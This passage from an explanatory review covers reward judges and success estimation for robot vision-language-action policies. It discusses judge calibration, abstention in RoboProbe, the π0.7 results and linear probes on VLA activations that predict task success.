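The judge described earlier accepted 45 successes and 95 failures from a robot with a 5% success rate, so 32% of its rewards went to successes. If it could identify 105 of those 140 attempts as doubtful and withheld rewards for them, 30 successes and 5 failures would remain. The share would rise to 86%, but the robot would get only a quarter as many rewards.

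Training can undo the judge's calibration by changing how often the robot succeeds. When the same judge accepts an attempt, the probability that it succeeded is 0.9 for a robot that succeeds half the time but only 0.32 for one that succeeds 5% of the time. A judge calibrated on the better robot would be far too confident about the worse one. Policies also start to fail in new ways during training, so engineers would need to keep labeling fresh attempts.

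They must also decide what to do with attempts the judge is unsure about. If they give these attempts a reward of 0, the robot learns to avoid anything the judge can't see clearly, even if it works. If they leave the attempts out of training, nothing discourages the robot from failing where the camera has a poor view. Having a person label some of the attempts would help with both problems.

Progress on uncertainty so far has mostly been in ranking. *CalVLA* (2026) notes that a VLA can keep issuing confident actions after missing a grasp. It uses the outcomes of attempts to adjust the probabilities that the VLA assigns to its own actions. The paper measures how well those probabilities rank failures above successes, which it explicitly distinguishes from calibration.

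RoboProbe can also withhold a verdict when the evidence behind a score is unusable. A separate model inspects this evidence without access to the score, for example by checking whether the software tracked the right object. It can request a repair, or abstain if the evidence remains unusable. In 52 videos, repairs to the contact check raised the AUROC from 0.791 to 0.923, but across all the videos and checks, the inspection raised the average only from 0.892 to 0.894.

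### The case for relying on scale

Researchers who favour larger models and datasets can reply that many of these additions may prove temporary. Most of the collision penalty's benefit disappeared when Wei and colleagues tripled the number of demonstrations. Explicit rules also cover only what someone thought to include. RoboProbe checks for five kinds of impossible event and the collision penalty for one kind of contact, and even a model that wrote its own list of conditions omitted reach. A model might learn about wet plates, worn finger pads and many other difficulties from a large dataset without anyone having to list them.

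*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this reply. Its single general model matched the separate versions of π\*0.6 that had practised espresso, boxes and laundry, without further training on each task, and completed more boxes and varied laundry per hour. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of longer, heavier arms, although its training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry. It did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with the same arms. A robot evidently doesn't need to have practised every task with every body.

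But π0.7 learned from outcomes too. Its data include failed attempts and recordings of π\*0.6 during reinforcement learning. Labels describe the robot's speed, quality and mistakes, and at run time the prompt specifies high quality and no mistakes. When Ai and colleagues removed either the robots' own attempts or the labels, performance fell on all the tasks they compared, most clearly in successes per hour. Scale made separate practice on each task unnecessary, but the model still relied on the results of earlier practice. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) takes a similar approach and pools a general policy's attempts across many tasks.

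A model trained by imitation may also learn more about success than its actions show. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of VLAs, leaving the VLAs unchanged. They compared attempts at the same task at the same point in time, so the classifier couldn't rely on task difficulty or elapsed time. A classifier using π0.5's activations ranked the better attempt higher about 92% of the time. Using it to choose among π0.5's proposed actions raised the success rate at pushing a plate from 26.7% to 44.3%.

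This supports the view that pretraining supplies much of the information needed to estimate feasibility. That information may not come from robot training, because activations from CLIP and another general image model also predicted success. The classifiers still needed a mixture of successful and failed attempts to learn which part of the activations to use.
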